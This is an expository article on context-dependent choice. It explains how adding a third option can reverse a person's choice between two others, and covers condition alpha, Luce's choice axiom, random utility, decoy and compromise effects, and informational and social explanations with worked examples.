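# Context-dependent choice: how a third option can reverse the ranking of two others

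## The restaurant example and the rules of choice it breaks

Context-dependent choice occurs when a person's choice between two options depends on what other options are available. Economists, psychologists, marketing researchers and philosophers study it because the usual theory of rational choice does not allow it. In that theory, a person has one ranking of all the options and picks the highest-ranked one available. The standard example is a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. He orders chicken when the choices are steak tartare and chicken, but orders steak tartare when frog legs are also available. Adding frog legs to the menu changes his choice between the other two dishes, even though he never orders them.

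The story comes from page 288 of *Games and Decisions* (1957), a survey of game theory by the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. According to the retrospective *This Week's Citation Classic*, the book stayed in print until 1986 and was the basic primer in its subject for at least two decades. In the original passage, as later writers usually quote it, a waiter offers a man salmon or steak. The man chooses salmon, and the waiter then returns to say that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs. The man detests both, and changes his order to steak. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) replaces the salmon with chicken, *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2012) changes the steak to steak tartare, and *Le comportement et le concept de choix* (Baccelli, 2013) has steamed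 fish instead of chicken. The logic does not depend on the food or on whether the kitchen adds one unwanted dish or two.

A joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser has the same structure. In the version that *Lemon Tart or Ice Cream?* retells, he orders lemon tart rather than apple pie, hears that there is also ice cream, and says that in that case he will have the apple pie. The joke is funny because Morgenbesser has no reason to switch, while the diner switches because he takes frog legs as a sign of a skilled chef. Their choices still follow the same pattern, and the formal rules below apply to the pattern, whatever the reasons behind it.

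### Choice functions and condition alpha

A menu is the set of options available on one occasion of choice. A choice function is a rule that gives the option a person takes from each menu. Rubinstein describes it as a person's answers to a long questionnaire, with one question per menu about which option they would choose. Each answer is exactly one option. Because a menu is only a set, the description leaves out the order of the items, any repetition among them and any default. The answers are hypothetical, and an observer may see only a few of them, so the waiter's walk back from the kitchen has no role in the theory. As Baccelli notes, the menus that a choice function covers do not form a sequence, so the theory compares what the diner would do in two situations, regardless of which came first.

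The diner breaks condition alpha, the rule that a person who takes an option from a menu still takes it when other options are removed. In symbols, let C(A) be the option taken from menu A. If A is part of B, and C(B) is in A, then C(A) = C(B). For example, someone who picks the apple from an apple, a pear and an orange should also pick the apple from an apple and a pear. Baccelli describes this as the weakest of the classical consistency properties of choice, and as hard to resist as a norm.

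Condition alpha matters because it holds exactly when some fixed ranking explains all of a person's choices, meaning that the person always chooses the highest-ranked option on the menu. This equivalence holds whenever the person's choice function covers at least every pair and every triple of options.

Someone with a fixed ranking takes x from a large menu only if x outranks everything else on it. Then x also outranks everything else on any part of that menu that includes it, so the person would take x from the smaller menu too.

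For the other direction, Rubinstein builds the ranking from pairs, placing x above y whenever the person takes x from {x, y}. This orders every pair, but the orders might run in a circle, with x above y, y above z, and z above x. In that case, any choice from all three options would break condition alpha, because the person rejects x when offered {x, z}, y when offered {x, y}, and z when offered {y, z}. The person has to take something, so nobody who satisfies condition alpha can have such a circle, and the pairs form a ranking. The ranking also predicts choices from larger menus. If the person took x from a menu that contained a higher-ranked y, condition alpha would require them to take x from {x, y}, but y ranks above x because they take y from that pair.

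The diner chooses steak tartare from the three-dish menu. The two-dish menu also contains steak tartare, so condition alpha requires him to choose it there too, but he chooses chicken. Equivalently, no single ranking of the dishes can account for both choices, because his choice from the two-dish menu puts chicken above steak tartare and his choice from the three-dish menu reverses that order. Switching to the frog legs when they were added would have needed no explanation, since a person may well like them best.

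Condition alpha is quite demanding even with three options. A person can choose either option from each of the three pairs and any option from the triple, which makes 24 possible choice functions. Only six of them satisfy the condition, one for each way of ranking three things. In another six, the choices from the pairs form a cycle, so any choice from the triple violates the condition. In the remaining 12, the choices from the pairs form a ranking, but the person doesn't choose the top-ranked option from the triple.

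The diner belongs among those 12 if, as in the original story, he would take either of the other dishes over frog legs. His pairwise choices are then consistent (chicken, then steak tartare, then frog legs), so a study that offered him only two dishes at a time would find nothing odd. Many other people are inconsistent even when they compare two options at a time. Rubinstein asked 458 students to compare nine travel packages in pairs, with "indifferent" as a permitted answer. Only 57 of them, or 12%, gave answers free of intransitivities, and the median student had seven triples that contained one. Many of the inconsistencies involved two packages that were the same, with the features listed in a different order.

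Condition alpha concerns what a person chooses, not how they decide, so even a procedure that looks nothing like maximising can satisfy it. Rubinstein shows that this is true of satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea of going through the options in a fixed order and taking the first one that is good enough, or the last one if none is. If some of the rejected options are removed, the chosen option is still the first acceptable one, or still the last on the list. But the procedure can violate the condition if the order depends on the length of the list. Suppose an employer goes through short lists of candidates alphabetically and long lists by social security number. The first acceptable candidate on the long list may come second among the acceptable ones when only three names remain, and the employer then hires someone else. The extra candidates carry no information and nobody has any feelings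 about them. They only change the order in which the employer reads the list.

The diner's choices can be explained by giving him two rankings, one for evenings with frog legs on the menu and another for evenings without. Kalai and colleagues studied this kind of explanation in general, asking how many rankings are needed to account for a choice function if each choice must be best according to at least one of them. The diner needs two. They also proved that N − 1 rankings are enough for any choice function over N options, and that as N grows almost every choice function needs that many. With three options, two rankings can therefore explain every possible pattern of choice, so the fact that they explain the diner's choices is no evidence that he has two rankings. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation also appeals in his case because a simple rule determines when each ranking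 applies. The choices alone cannot justify that rule, which needs an account of what a customer learns from seeing frog legs on the menu.

All of this assumes that the person takes exactly one option. If a person may regard several options as equally good, condition alpha needs a second condition alongside it. When two options tie for best on a small menu, either both or neither must be among the best on any larger menu that includes everything on the small one.

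### Probabilities and three rules of different strength

Unlike the diner, real people choose differently from the same menu on different days, and experiments usually report how many people in a group took each option. The theory therefore works with probabilities. *Stochastic choice theory* (Strzalecki, 2024) is a book-length treatment of the field. The notation p(x, A) means the probability that x is chosen from menu A. In data, this corresponds to a choice share, which is the proportion of people who choose x, or the proportion of one person's repeated trials in which they choose x.

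Luce proposed the best-known rule in 1959, two years after the book with Raiffa. Give each option a positive weight u that does not depend on the menu, and let people choose in proportion to the weights:

p(x, A) = u(x) / (sum of the weights of all options in A).

Dividing p(x, A) by p(y, A) cancels the sum and leaves u(x)/u(y), so the odds of choosing x over y are the same on every menu that contains both. This is the constant-ratio rule. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) recounts Luce's proof that shares fit his model, with fixed positive weights, if and only if they keep the odds constant for every pair.

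Luce also stated this rule in another form, which he called the choice axiom. Under the axiom, a choice from a large menu A can be treated as two steps, first narrowing A to some part B and then choosing within B. The probability of choosing x from A equals the probability of narrowing to B multiplied by the probability of choosing x from B alone. When B is the pair {x, y}, the probability of narrowing to B appears in the formulas for both x and y. It cancels when one formula is divided by the other, so the odds of x against y are the same on the large menu as in the pair.

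Luce thought his choice axiom was very close to condition alpha, and in 1977 he described it as a "canon of probabilistic rationality". Others thought that a rule about probabilities belonged in a different category from a rule about single choices. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, settled the matter largely in Luce's favour. They dropped the requirement that every option have some chance of being chosen, and proved that the axiom is equivalent to two conditions together. The first is that the options a person ever chooses from a menu are the best ones according to a fixed preference. The second is that the person breaks ties among those options with probabilities whose ratios stay the same from menu to menu. Choosing by a fixed preference satisfies condition alpha and its companion condition for ties, and the proportional tie-breaking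 is an additional requirement.

That additional demand is strong, and it fails in ordinary cases, such as when a new option resembles one of the old ones more than the other. Debreu and McFadden gave examples of this, the most famous being the red bus and the blue bus. A weaker rule is regularity, under which adding an option never raises the probability that a person chooses an existing one. Regularity allows a new dish to draw customers away from chicken and steak at different rates, but not to increase the share who order either.

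The random utility model is less restrictive than the constant-ratio rule but more restrictive than regularity. In this model, each choice is the best available option according to a ranking drawn at random from a distribution that does not depend on the menu. The distribution can represent a population of people with different tastes or one person whose tastes fluctuate. If the distribution could change with the menu, the model would fit any data, just as a separate ranking for each menu would fit any choice function.

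Every random utility model satisfies regularity because each ranking satisfies condition alpha. If a ranking puts x first on the larger menu, it also puts x first on any smaller menu that contains x, so adding options cannot make x more likely to be chosen. The Luce model is a special case of random utility, a fact that *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) describes as well known. The constant-ratio rule therefore implies random utility, and random utility implies regularity. Neither converse holds in general, although with only three options in all, regularity on every menu guarantees that some distribution of rankings fits the shares.

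Suppose 100 people split evenly between X and Y, and then the menu gains a third option, Z.

| Shares after Z joins (X / Y / Z) | Odds of X to Y | Constant-ratio rule | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 1 to 1 | holds | holds |
| 45 / 35 / 20 | 9 to 7 | fails | holds |
| 60 / 38 / 2 | 30 to 19 | fails | fails |

Luce's model produces the first row with weights of 2, 2 and 1. It cannot produce the second, because Z takes 15 customers from Y and only five from X. A random utility model can produce the second row if 45 people rank X first, 35 rank Y first, 15 rank Z first and Y second, and five rank Z first and X second. Without Z, the last two groups go to their second choices, which restores the even split. No set of rankings produces the third row, because X has ten more customers than it had without Z, and adding an option cannot increase the number of people who choose X if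 their rankings stay fixed.

When a chooser has no randomness, all probabilities are zero or one, and regularity and the constant-ratio rule are both equivalent to condition alpha. The diner is the extreme case, since his probability of ordering steak tartare goes from zero to one when the frog legs appear. Once choices are partly random, a theory can give up the constant-ratio rule and keep regularity. Much of the argument over context effects (systematic changes in the choice between given options caused by the other options on the menu) is about which of the two rules the evidence contradicts.

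### What group shares can and cannot show

Suppose that 45 people out of 100 choose X and 55 choose Y. When Z is added to the menu, 45 choose X, 35 choose Y and 20 choose Z. X now leads Y, so the group has reversed its ranking as the diner did. Yet each person may have a fixed ranking: 45 put X first, 35 put Y first, and 20 put Z first, Y second and X last. Those 20 chose Y when Z was unavailable and switched to Z when it was added, and nobody switched from Y to X. *Lemon Tart or Ice Cream?* explains the 2000 presidential election in Florida this way. George Bush beat Al Gore there by 537 votes, while Ralph Nader received 97,488. On this account, most of Nader's voters would otherwise have voted for Gore. If so, the result in Florida depended on Nader's presence, even though no individual voter needed to reverse a preference as Morgenbesser did.

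Pooled data can also violate Luce's constant-ratio rule when every individual obeys it. Imagine a population in which half the people choose between X and Y at 80 to 20, and the other half at 20 to 80. When Z is added, the shares of X, Y and Z become 64, 16 and 20 percent in the first half, and 10, 40 and 50 percent in the second. The odds of X to Y are still 4 to 1 in the first half and 1 to 4 in the second, so everyone obeys the rule. Yet the pooled shares of X and Y have gone from 50 percent each to 37 and 28 percent, with 35 percent for Z. An experimenter who saw only the totals would correctly report that they violate the rule, but would be wrong to conclude that the individuals do.

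If adding an option raises no individual's probability of choosing X, it cannot raise the average of those probabilities. A breach of regularity in group data therefore shows that some individuals breach it too, provided that the people who saw the short menu and those who saw the long one are alike, which random assignment ensures up to sampling error. In the third row of the table, X's share rose from 50% to 60%, so at least ten people in every hundred must be willing to take Y from the pair but X from the triple, which condition alpha rules out. A small rise in an existing option's share is therefore stronger evidence against fixed rankings than a large shift in the odds.

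Ten in a hundred is only a minimum, because people who switch from X to Y cancel out people who switch from Y to X. The shares could stay the same even if many people reversed their choices. Asking the same person twice does not solve the problem either, because that person's tastes may fluctuate. Someone may choose Y from the pair on Monday and X from the triple on Tuesday because their ranking changed in between, and might have chosen X from the pair on Tuesday too. A single reversal by one person is therefore compatible with random utility. Showing that the third option made the difference requires repeated trials or many people.

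The literature uses the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for several of these conditions. Kalai and colleagues use it for condition alpha, while *Frame-dependent Random Utility* uses it for the constant-ratio rule. Kenneth Arrow's condition of that name, in voting theory, requires society's ranking of two candidates to depend only on how the voters rank those two. It compares different sets of voters' rankings, whereas condition alpha compares different menus. John Nash's version, in bargaining theory, has the same form as condition alpha but applies to the agreement that two parties reach. If an agreement solves a larger bargaining problem, it must also solve any smaller one that still contains it and has the same fallback if talks fail.

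### A map with two attributes

Most experiments on context effects use options that differ in two respects, so they can be drawn as points on a graph. Let X and Y be two flats, each scored for size and location, where higher is better. X = (8, 4) is large but poorly located, and Y = (4, 8) is small but well located. Neither is better in both respects, so the choice depends on how much a person cares about size relative to location.

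Suppose we add a third flat, D = (7, 3). It is smaller and worse placed than X, so nobody who has looked at both should want it. Compared with Y, it is larger but has a worse location. Researchers call this asymmetric dominance, meaning that the added option is worse than one of the others in at least one respect and better in none, but is not worse than the other in every respect. A flat at (8, 3) would also qualify. The added option is called the decoy, X is the target because the decoy is meant to help it, and Y is the competitor. These roles depend only on where the decoy sits, so a decoy at (3, 7) would make Y the target.

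The standard theory makes a sharp prediction here. Suppose that a person gives size a weight w between 0 and 1, gives location the remaining weight 1 − w, and takes the flat with the highest weighted score. The three scores are:

- X: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w
- Y: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w
- D: 7w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 4w

X beats Y whenever w is above one half. The decoy, D, scores one point less than X at every value of w, so it never wins. If weights are spread evenly over the population, X and Y get 50% each, with or without the decoy. More complicated tastes do not change this much. As long as everyone has a fixed ranking that puts more of a good thing above less, nobody chooses the decoy, and adding it does not change the shares of X and Y.

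Luce's original model predicts a slightly different result because it gives every option a positive weight, even D, which no one has a reason to choose. The decoy therefore takes a few customers from X and Y, in proportion to their existing shares. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, the report of the first decoy experiment, notes that many models of consumer behaviour shared this assumption of proportional loss. X cannot gain from the decoy's arrival in either model, but the paper reported violations of regularity.

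One way to measure whether a decoy has helped is to check whether the target's share of all choices has risen, which tests regularity directly. Another is to check whether the target's share has risen among people who chose either the target or the competitor. This second measure is more sensitive but gives weaker evidence. In the example where X went from 45 against 55 to 45 against 35, its share of the choices between X and Y rose from 45% to 56%, although no one had changed their mind. When nobody chooses the decoy, the two measures agree.

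If people are free to choose nothing, a third option can also reverse the ranking of two others without violating regularity. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) presents a model that satisfies regularity across menus, yet in which adding an asymmetrically dominated third option changes which of the other two people choose more often. The model includes a default, so the shares of the options on the menu need not add up to 100%. An experiment that forces people to choose between the flats therefore tests something slightly different from one that lets them walk away.

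## When the menu carries information about the options

The diner's switch makes sense if he does not know how good the kitchen is. Steak tartare is raw beef and needs a skilled chef, while chicken is a safe order almost anywhere. On the usual reading, which Rubinstein also gives, a kitchen that offers frog legs probably has an expert chef, so the steak becomes worth the risk. The longer menu changes the diner's estimate of how the steak will turn out but not his tastes.

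Suppose 40 of every 100 restaurants have a good chef. Good chefs offer frog legs with probability 0.6 and poor ones with probability 0.1, so 24 restaurants with a good chef and six with a poor one have frog legs on the menu. A diner who sees frog legs on the menu therefore has a 24 in 30 chance of a good chef, or 0.8. Of the 70 restaurants without frog legs, only 16 have a good chef, a chance of about 0.23. Suppose also that the diner values steak tartare at 10 from a good chef and 0 from a poor one, chicken at 5 from either, and frog legs at 1.

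| Menu | Chance of a good chef | Steak tartare | Chicken | Frog legs | He orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With frog legs | 0.8 | 8 | 5 | 1 | steak tartare |
| Without frog legs | 0.23 | 2.3 | 5 | – | chicken |

A diner who always ordered chicken would get 5 on average, and one who always ordered steak would get 4. A diner who uses the menu to choose between them gets 8 in 30% of restaurants and 5 in the rest, which averages 5.9. If he followed condition alpha, treating a steak as the same option wherever he finds it, he would lose at least 0.9 per meal.

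The reversal requires the frog legs to be strong enough evidence of a good chef. If poor chefs offered them with probability 0.5, seeing them would raise the chance of a good chef only from 0.4 to 0.44, and the diner would stay with chicken. The chef's quality also has to affect one dish more than the other. If a good chef added 10 points to the chicken as well as to the steak, chicken would stay five points ahead on both menus.

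### The epistemic value of a menu

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls this the epistemic value of a menu, meaning what a person can learn about the options from the menu itself. In his example, the extra option makes an existing one less appealing. Someone would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Baccelli points out that the diner knows from the start that he is unsure about the restaurant, whereas the guest may not have wondered about his host until the host offered cocaine.

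Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Baccelli agrees, and imagines a twin of the guest who has the same beliefs but does not care what company he keeps. If the twin also accepted the first invitation and refused the second, his choices would match the guest's exactly but make no sense.

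Baccelli is less convinced that the guest violates condition alpha, because the reversal depends on the order in which he sees the menus. If he hears about the cocaine first and the host later offers only tea, he will presumably refuse both times, because he already knows that the host uses cocaine. The reversal also disappears if the guest sees both menus at once, or if he can revise his first answer after seeing the second menu. A choice function doesn't represent order, so Baccelli thinks it should record what a person would choose after learning everything they can from the menus. On that view, the guest always declines and the diner always orders steak.

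Baccelli concedes that his objection assumes the different menus help to describe a single real situation, with one host or one kitchen. If each menu is a separate hypothetical situation, the diner can keep both of his answers, ordering chicken in a restaurant that had never offered frog legs and steak in one that did. But Baccelli argues that this reading weakens Sen's case, because a defender of condition alpha can then say that the two situations differ in more than the menu.

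The worked example uses the hypothetical reading, since its two probabilities describe different groups of restaurants. Experiments that show a short menu to one group of people and a long menu to another also use this reading, and the order objection cannot explain away a reversal in their results. The objection does suggest a test for experiments that use the same people twice. If the diner has seen frog legs on the menu and the waiter then says that they have run out, the chance of a good chef is still 0.8, so an informational account predicts that he will stay with the steak.

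### What buyers learn from a product range

Shoppers can draw similar inferences from the products on sale, including some about themselves. Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, proposed that people often know how their tastes compare with other people's but not which product suits them. They can then use the range on sale to work out what to buy.

Suppose a new hiker doesn't know how many litres a rucksack should hold, but expects to carry about as much as the average hiker. If a shop sells rucksacks of 40, 55 and 70 litres, she buys the 55. If it sells 25, 40 and 55 litres, she buys the 40. She wants a rucksack for an average load in both shops, but her choice between the 40 and the 55 depends on the third size on sale. This produces a compromise effect, in which an option gains share when an added extreme option makes it the middle one. Wernerfelt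 derives the effect by assuming fully rational buyers, although most researchers had treated it as a departure from rationality.

The hiker's rule works only if the shop's range reflects what hikers need, and a shop may have other reasons for stocking a product. Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, therefore modelled the seller as well as the buyers. Some consumers in the model do not know which product is best for them, but do know where they stand in the distribution of tastes. If the firm offers a full product line, they can use that knowledge to find the right product. If the fixed cost of producing each variety leads the firm to drop some, the shorter line is less informative, and these consumers fall back on their prior beliefs. Their choices from the shorter line can therefore contradict their choices from the full line.

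The firm can exploit this by adding what Kamenica calls a premium loss leader, an expensive product of excessive quality that loses money but increases demand for the others. The shop in the rucksack example might stock a 70-litre model for this reason, even if hardly anyone buys it.

The model also explains choice overload, the finding that people sometimes buy less when they have more products to choose from. A firm with a short line sells the most popular varieties, so even a random pick has a good chance of suiting the customer. Suppose 50% of customers like one flavour of jam, 30% like a second, and 10% like each of two others. A random choice between the two most popular flavours succeeds 40% of the time, but a random choice among all four succeeds only 25% of the time. An uninformed customer may therefore sensibly buy from the short range and walk away from the long one. The Overcoming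 Bias post *Why We Like Middle Options, Small Menus* quotes Kamenica's paper and says this kind of inference is likely to explain a lot of consumer behaviour, because real product ranges contain information.

Another familiar example is the habit of ordering the second-cheapest wine. A customer who always does this picks the wine at 25 from a list priced at 20, 25 and 30, but picks the wine at 30 if the list starts at 25. Adding the wine at 20 reverses the choice between the other two. Kalai and colleagues, who report this as an anecdote from the economist Daniel McFadden, suggest that the customer may think the cheapest wine on a list is undrinkable. This makes sense only if the wine at 25 is more likely to be bad when it is the cheapest on the list, which depends on how restaurants put their lists together.

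Kalai and colleagues also proved that it takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up, to explain every choice made by someone who always takes the second-best option from a set of N. With 16 wines that makes four rankings, whereas a single belief about cheap wine would explain all the choices. A customer embarrassed to order the cheapest bottle would behave the same way.

People can also learn from a long product range which differences matter. *The Discriminating Consumer* (Bertini, Wathieu and Iyengar) reports three controlled experiments and one natural experiment in which people would pay more for high-quality products and less for low-quality ones when they saw a denser set of alternatives. The researchers suggest that people take a crowded shelf as a sign that other buyers care about small differences in quality. In the chocolate experiment, according to Columbia Business School's *How Consumers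 Discriminate*, people who saw 21 options offered 33% less for a low-quality chocolate than people who saw five. In another experiment, people who saw 27 wines rather than nine offered less for a Sauvignon Blanc from the cheapest price tier and more for one from the average tier. The researchers ran the wine experiment to rule out the explanation that people simply inferred a wider range of quality from a longer list.

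### A third option as evidence when values are uncertain

In all these cases, buyers learn from the decisions of whoever put the menu together. But a third option can be informative even if the menu was produced by chance. Suppose the values of X, Y and D are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the chooser knows nothing else about them. All six rankings are equally likely, so the chance that X is better than Y is 1/2. If she then learns that X is better than D, only three rankings remain: XYD, XDY and YXD. X is ahead of Y in two of them, so the chance rises to 2/3. It rises because beating D is evidence that X is good, and she has no such evidence about Y.

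This argument comes from Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, who built a fuller model for choices between gambles. Each gamble offers some probability of winning a prize, and its expected value is the probability multiplied by the prize. The model has four steps:

1. The chooser estimates the expected value of each gamble, with random error.
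2. She compares the gambles on each attribute separately, noting which probability is higher and which prize is larger. These comparisons are also fallible, but their errors are at least partly independent of the errors in step 1.
3. She combines both kinds of observation with what she knows about the gambles that usually come up.
4. She chooses the gamble with the highest expected value given all of this.

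The comparisons help only when the estimates in step 1 are noisy. In that case, a chooser who uses both earns more on average than one who relies on the estimates alone.

A simpler calculation shows why the comparisons matter. Let probabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and prizes anywhere between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely and the two independent of each other. Suppose that the chooser can see only how the gambles rank on each attribute. Among three random draws, the highest lies on average three-quarters of the way up the range, the middle one halfway and the lowest a quarter of the way. Among two, the averages are two-thirds and one-third. X always has a better probability than Y, and Y has a larger prize. The expected values are then:

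| Third gamble | X | Y | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $22.22 | $22.22 | – |
| D is worse than X on both attributes, but has a better probability than Y | $37.50 | $18.75 | $12.50 |
| D is worse than Y on both attributes, but has a larger prize than X | $18.75 | $37.50 | $12.50 |
| D has a larger prize than Y and a lower probability, so Y is in the middle | $18.75 | $25.00 | $18.75 |

In the second row, D falls between X and Y on probability but not on prizes. This suggests a wide gap in probability, which favors X because X is better on that attribute. Moving D next to Y favors Y instead. These are attraction effects, in which an asymmetrically dominated decoy raises the target's share relative to the competitor's. The last row shows a compromise effect, which also arises from what the ranks imply about the underlying values.

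Howes and colleagues tested the full model on gambles from an experiment by the psychologist Douglas Wedell. One pair offered an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, which are worth $9.96 and $10.05 on average. The decoy was either a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble on both attributes, or a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second on both. In about 20% of paired trials, people switched gambles when the decoy changed, each time choosing the one that dominated it. The model produces such reversals whenever its estimates contain some error. They become more common as errors in the estimates grow and rarer as errors in the comparisons grow. After fitting, the model's predictions were off by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and it correctly predicted no effect for a symmetric control decoy. When Howes and colleagues fitted it only to the rate of reversals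 in the opposite direction, it got the pattern right but predicted larger effects than people showed.

The model also predicts a similarity effect, in which an added option takes more choices from the option it resembles than from the other. If D is almost the same as X, some choices that would have gone to X go to D instead.

The account by Howes and colleagues makes a more distinctive prediction about phantom decoys, which are options that people see but cannot choose, and that are better than the target. If the target X loses to an unavailable D, the three-option argument works in reverse. The chance that X is better than Y falls to 1/3, so people should choose X less often. An experiment with monetary gambles found this, but earlier experiments with consumer products mostly found the opposite. In one of those, with 262 participants, the decoy reliably helped the target in a group of 79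 and hurt it in a group of 27, while the other 156 showed little consistent effect. Howes and colleagues take the group of 27 as support for their account, but most participants did not behave as it predicts.

These rules help only when the gambles resemble the ones the chooser has learned to expect. In Wedell's experiment, the two main gambles were worth nearly the same, so people gained almost nothing by following the decoy. The effect also depends on how probabilities and prizes are correlated in the chooser's experience. In the model, the effect disappears and then reverses as this correlation approaches −1, because larger prizes then almost always come with proportionally lower chances of winning.

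### Natenzon's model and the frogs

Natenzon (2019), in *Random Choice and Learning*, also treats context effects as the best response of someone with imperfect information. His model, the Bayesian probit, relies on how easy the options are to compare. Similar options are easier to rank correctly than dissimilar options with the same values. For example, it's easier to see which of two triangles is larger if they have the same shape, even if the difference in area stays the same.

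The model gives each option i a true value μᵢ, which the chooser does not observe. She believes beforehand that the values are independent draws from one normal distribution. She then gets an impression Xᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where the error εᵢ is normal with variance 1/p. The precision, p, measures how much information she has. The errors for options i and j have a correlation σᵢⱼ, which is high for similar options. She chooses the option with the highest expected value given all her impressions, which may differ from the one that made the best impression. For a pair, the probability of choosing i over j is

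Φ( √(p/2) × (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(1 − σᵢⱼ) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A high correlation makes the denominator small, so the better option wins more often. The errors affect both impressions in nearly the same way and mostly cancel out when she compares them.

With three options, that cancellation can reverse a choice. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the errors also have variance 1, and X makes an impression of 1.0 and Y one of 1.2. Without a third option, the chooser halves both impressions to account for the noise. Her estimates are 0.5 for X and 0.6 for Y, so she takes Y. Now suppose the menu also includes D, which resembles X (their errors have a correlation of 0.9) and makes an impression of 0. Because the errors for X and D move together, the gap of 1.0 between their impressions is probably real. X's estimate rises to 0.63, while Y's stays at 0.6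 because its error is unrelated to the others, so she now takes X even though the impressions of X and Y haven't changed.

D can hurt Y even if D turns out to be better than X, because whichever of the two looks better in the easy comparison gains an advantage over Y. A compromise effect can arise in a similar way when the middle option is easier to compare with each extreme than the extremes are with each other. All these effects fade as the precision grows, because the chooser's estimates approach the true values and the other options provide no further information.

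In the 2016 talk *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, Natenzon applied the model to an experiment by the biologists Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan, in which female túngara frogs chose among recorded male calls. The last row of the table shows a phantom condition, in which the females heard C but could not choose it.

| Calls | Observed shares (A / B / C) | Bayesian probit | Best random utility model |
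|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 37 / 63 / – | 37 / 63 / – | 48 / 52 / – |
| A, B and C | 55 / 28 / 17 | 57 / 26 / 17 | 48 / 35 / 17 |
| A and B, with C unavailable | 61 / 39 / – | 60 / 40 / – | 48 / 52 / – |

The females preferred B to A when only those two were offered, but preferred A to B once C was added. When C was paired with each of the others, A beat it 84 to 16 and B beat it only 69 to 31, even though B seemed the better call. Natenzon argues that A and C are easy to compare, and in the fitted model their errors have a correlation of 0.95. B is also the most valuable call in the model, so by this explanation the females always preferred B but made more mistakes when C was present.

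The close fit is weak evidence, because the model estimates seven quantities from data with only six independent shares. Natenzon also fitted the models without the phantom condition and then predicted it. The Bayesian probit predicted a 61% share for A, matching the observed share, while the random utility model predicted 42%. This prediction is better evidence than the fit, although the remaining data can hardly determine all seven quantities. The result also agrees with the test that follows from Baccelli's objection, since C still affected the choice when the females had heard it but could not choose it.

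### Separating inference from other causes

In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects* (1997), Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer tried to measure how much inference contributes to these effects. They ran a standard context-effect experiment and also asked participants where they thought the available products stood in the market, on a line from cheap and basic to expensive and high-quality. From these answers they calculated how far choices should shift if inference were the only cause. The predicted shift was about two-thirds of the average context effect for their products. People evidently learn from the options on offer, but inference did not account for about a third of the effect.

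Gambles with stated odds remove the kind of uncertainty the diner faces, because the probability and the prize are all there is to know about them. A decoy therefore cannot reveal hidden quality. Wedell's participants still reversed their choices, so guesses about hidden quality cannot be the only cause of context effects. Their reversals could still come from the noisy calculation Howes and colleagues describe. Ordinary products leave more room for guessing, even when the experimenter lists their attributes. *Jack of All Trades or Master of One?* (2006) describes one such guess, in which consumers expect a product that stands out on one attribute to perform worse on another.

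If noisy calculation causes the attraction effect, the decoy should matter less when one of the main options is clearly better. Farmer and colleagues varied the gap in expected value between two gambles in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, and the attraction effect weakened as the gap grew. The effect should also depend on how each person ranks the attributes, since a decoy that looks worse than the target to one person may not look worse to another. Hao and Lewis (2024) modelled these individual rankings and found that they partly explained why only some people reversed their choices.

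Time pressure is harder to interpret. When participants had between two and eight seconds to look at three options, attraction and compromise effects were weaker when they had less time. Howes and colleagues reproduce this by assuming that haste makes people worse at comparing attributes. But haste could also make people worse at estimating overall value, which strengthens the effects in the model.

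Telling people that a computer had picked the menu at random would distinguish between two kinds of inference. If they were learning from a seller's or a chef's decisions, the context effect should disappear, because frog legs on a randomly chosen menu reveal nothing about the chef. In the model of Howes and colleagues, the effect should remain, because the model already treats the options as random draws. *Explaining Choice Behavior* comes close to such a test. It proposes that people assume someone selected the options on purpose, and use this to work out which features matter. In its two experiments, participants were sensitive to whether the selection was intentional.

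Experience should weaken both kinds of inference. A regular customer who has eaten the steak many times knows how good the chef is, and should order the same dish whether or not frog legs are on the menu. If regulars switched as often as newcomers, that would count against the informational explanation.

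## When the menu changes what a choice means

In one of Sen's examples, a guest at a college tea party always takes the second-largest slice of cake. He would enjoy a bigger one, but he doesn't want to look greedy. Offered a small slice and a medium one, he takes the small one. If the plate also holds a large slice, he takes the medium one. He can see every slice, so he learns nothing about the cake from the large one, but its presence makes taking the medium slice modest rather than greedy.

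With the slices labelled S, M and L, the guest's choices are C({S, M, L}) = M and C({S, M}) = S. The slices on the second plate are all on the first, and M is among them, so condition alpha requires him to take M from the second plate, but he takes S. As with the diner, his choices from pairs form a ranking (S, then M, then L), and only his choice from the plate of three conflicts with it.

In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) explain how this differs from the restaurant. The diner's aim, a well-made steak, can be described without mentioning the rest of the menu, which only gives him evidence about how good the steak will be. The guest wants to avoid the largest slice, and which slice is largest depends on the others on the plate. More knowledge therefore removes the diner's reason to switch but not the guest's. Baccelli's objection about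 the order of the menus also loses its force here, because if someone takes the large slice before the plate reaches the guest, the medium slice becomes the largest and he takes the small one, whatever he saw earlier.

Two of Sen's other cases, both discussed by Baccelli, involve freedom rather than manners. In the first, a liberal reader in an authoritarian state reads the official newspaper when he could also read a dissident one or nothing. When the government bans the dissident paper, he reads nothing, because he does not want the government to choose for him. In the second, a person fasts when there is plenty of food, but if there is only a little, he eats it, because going without would no longer be a free refusal.

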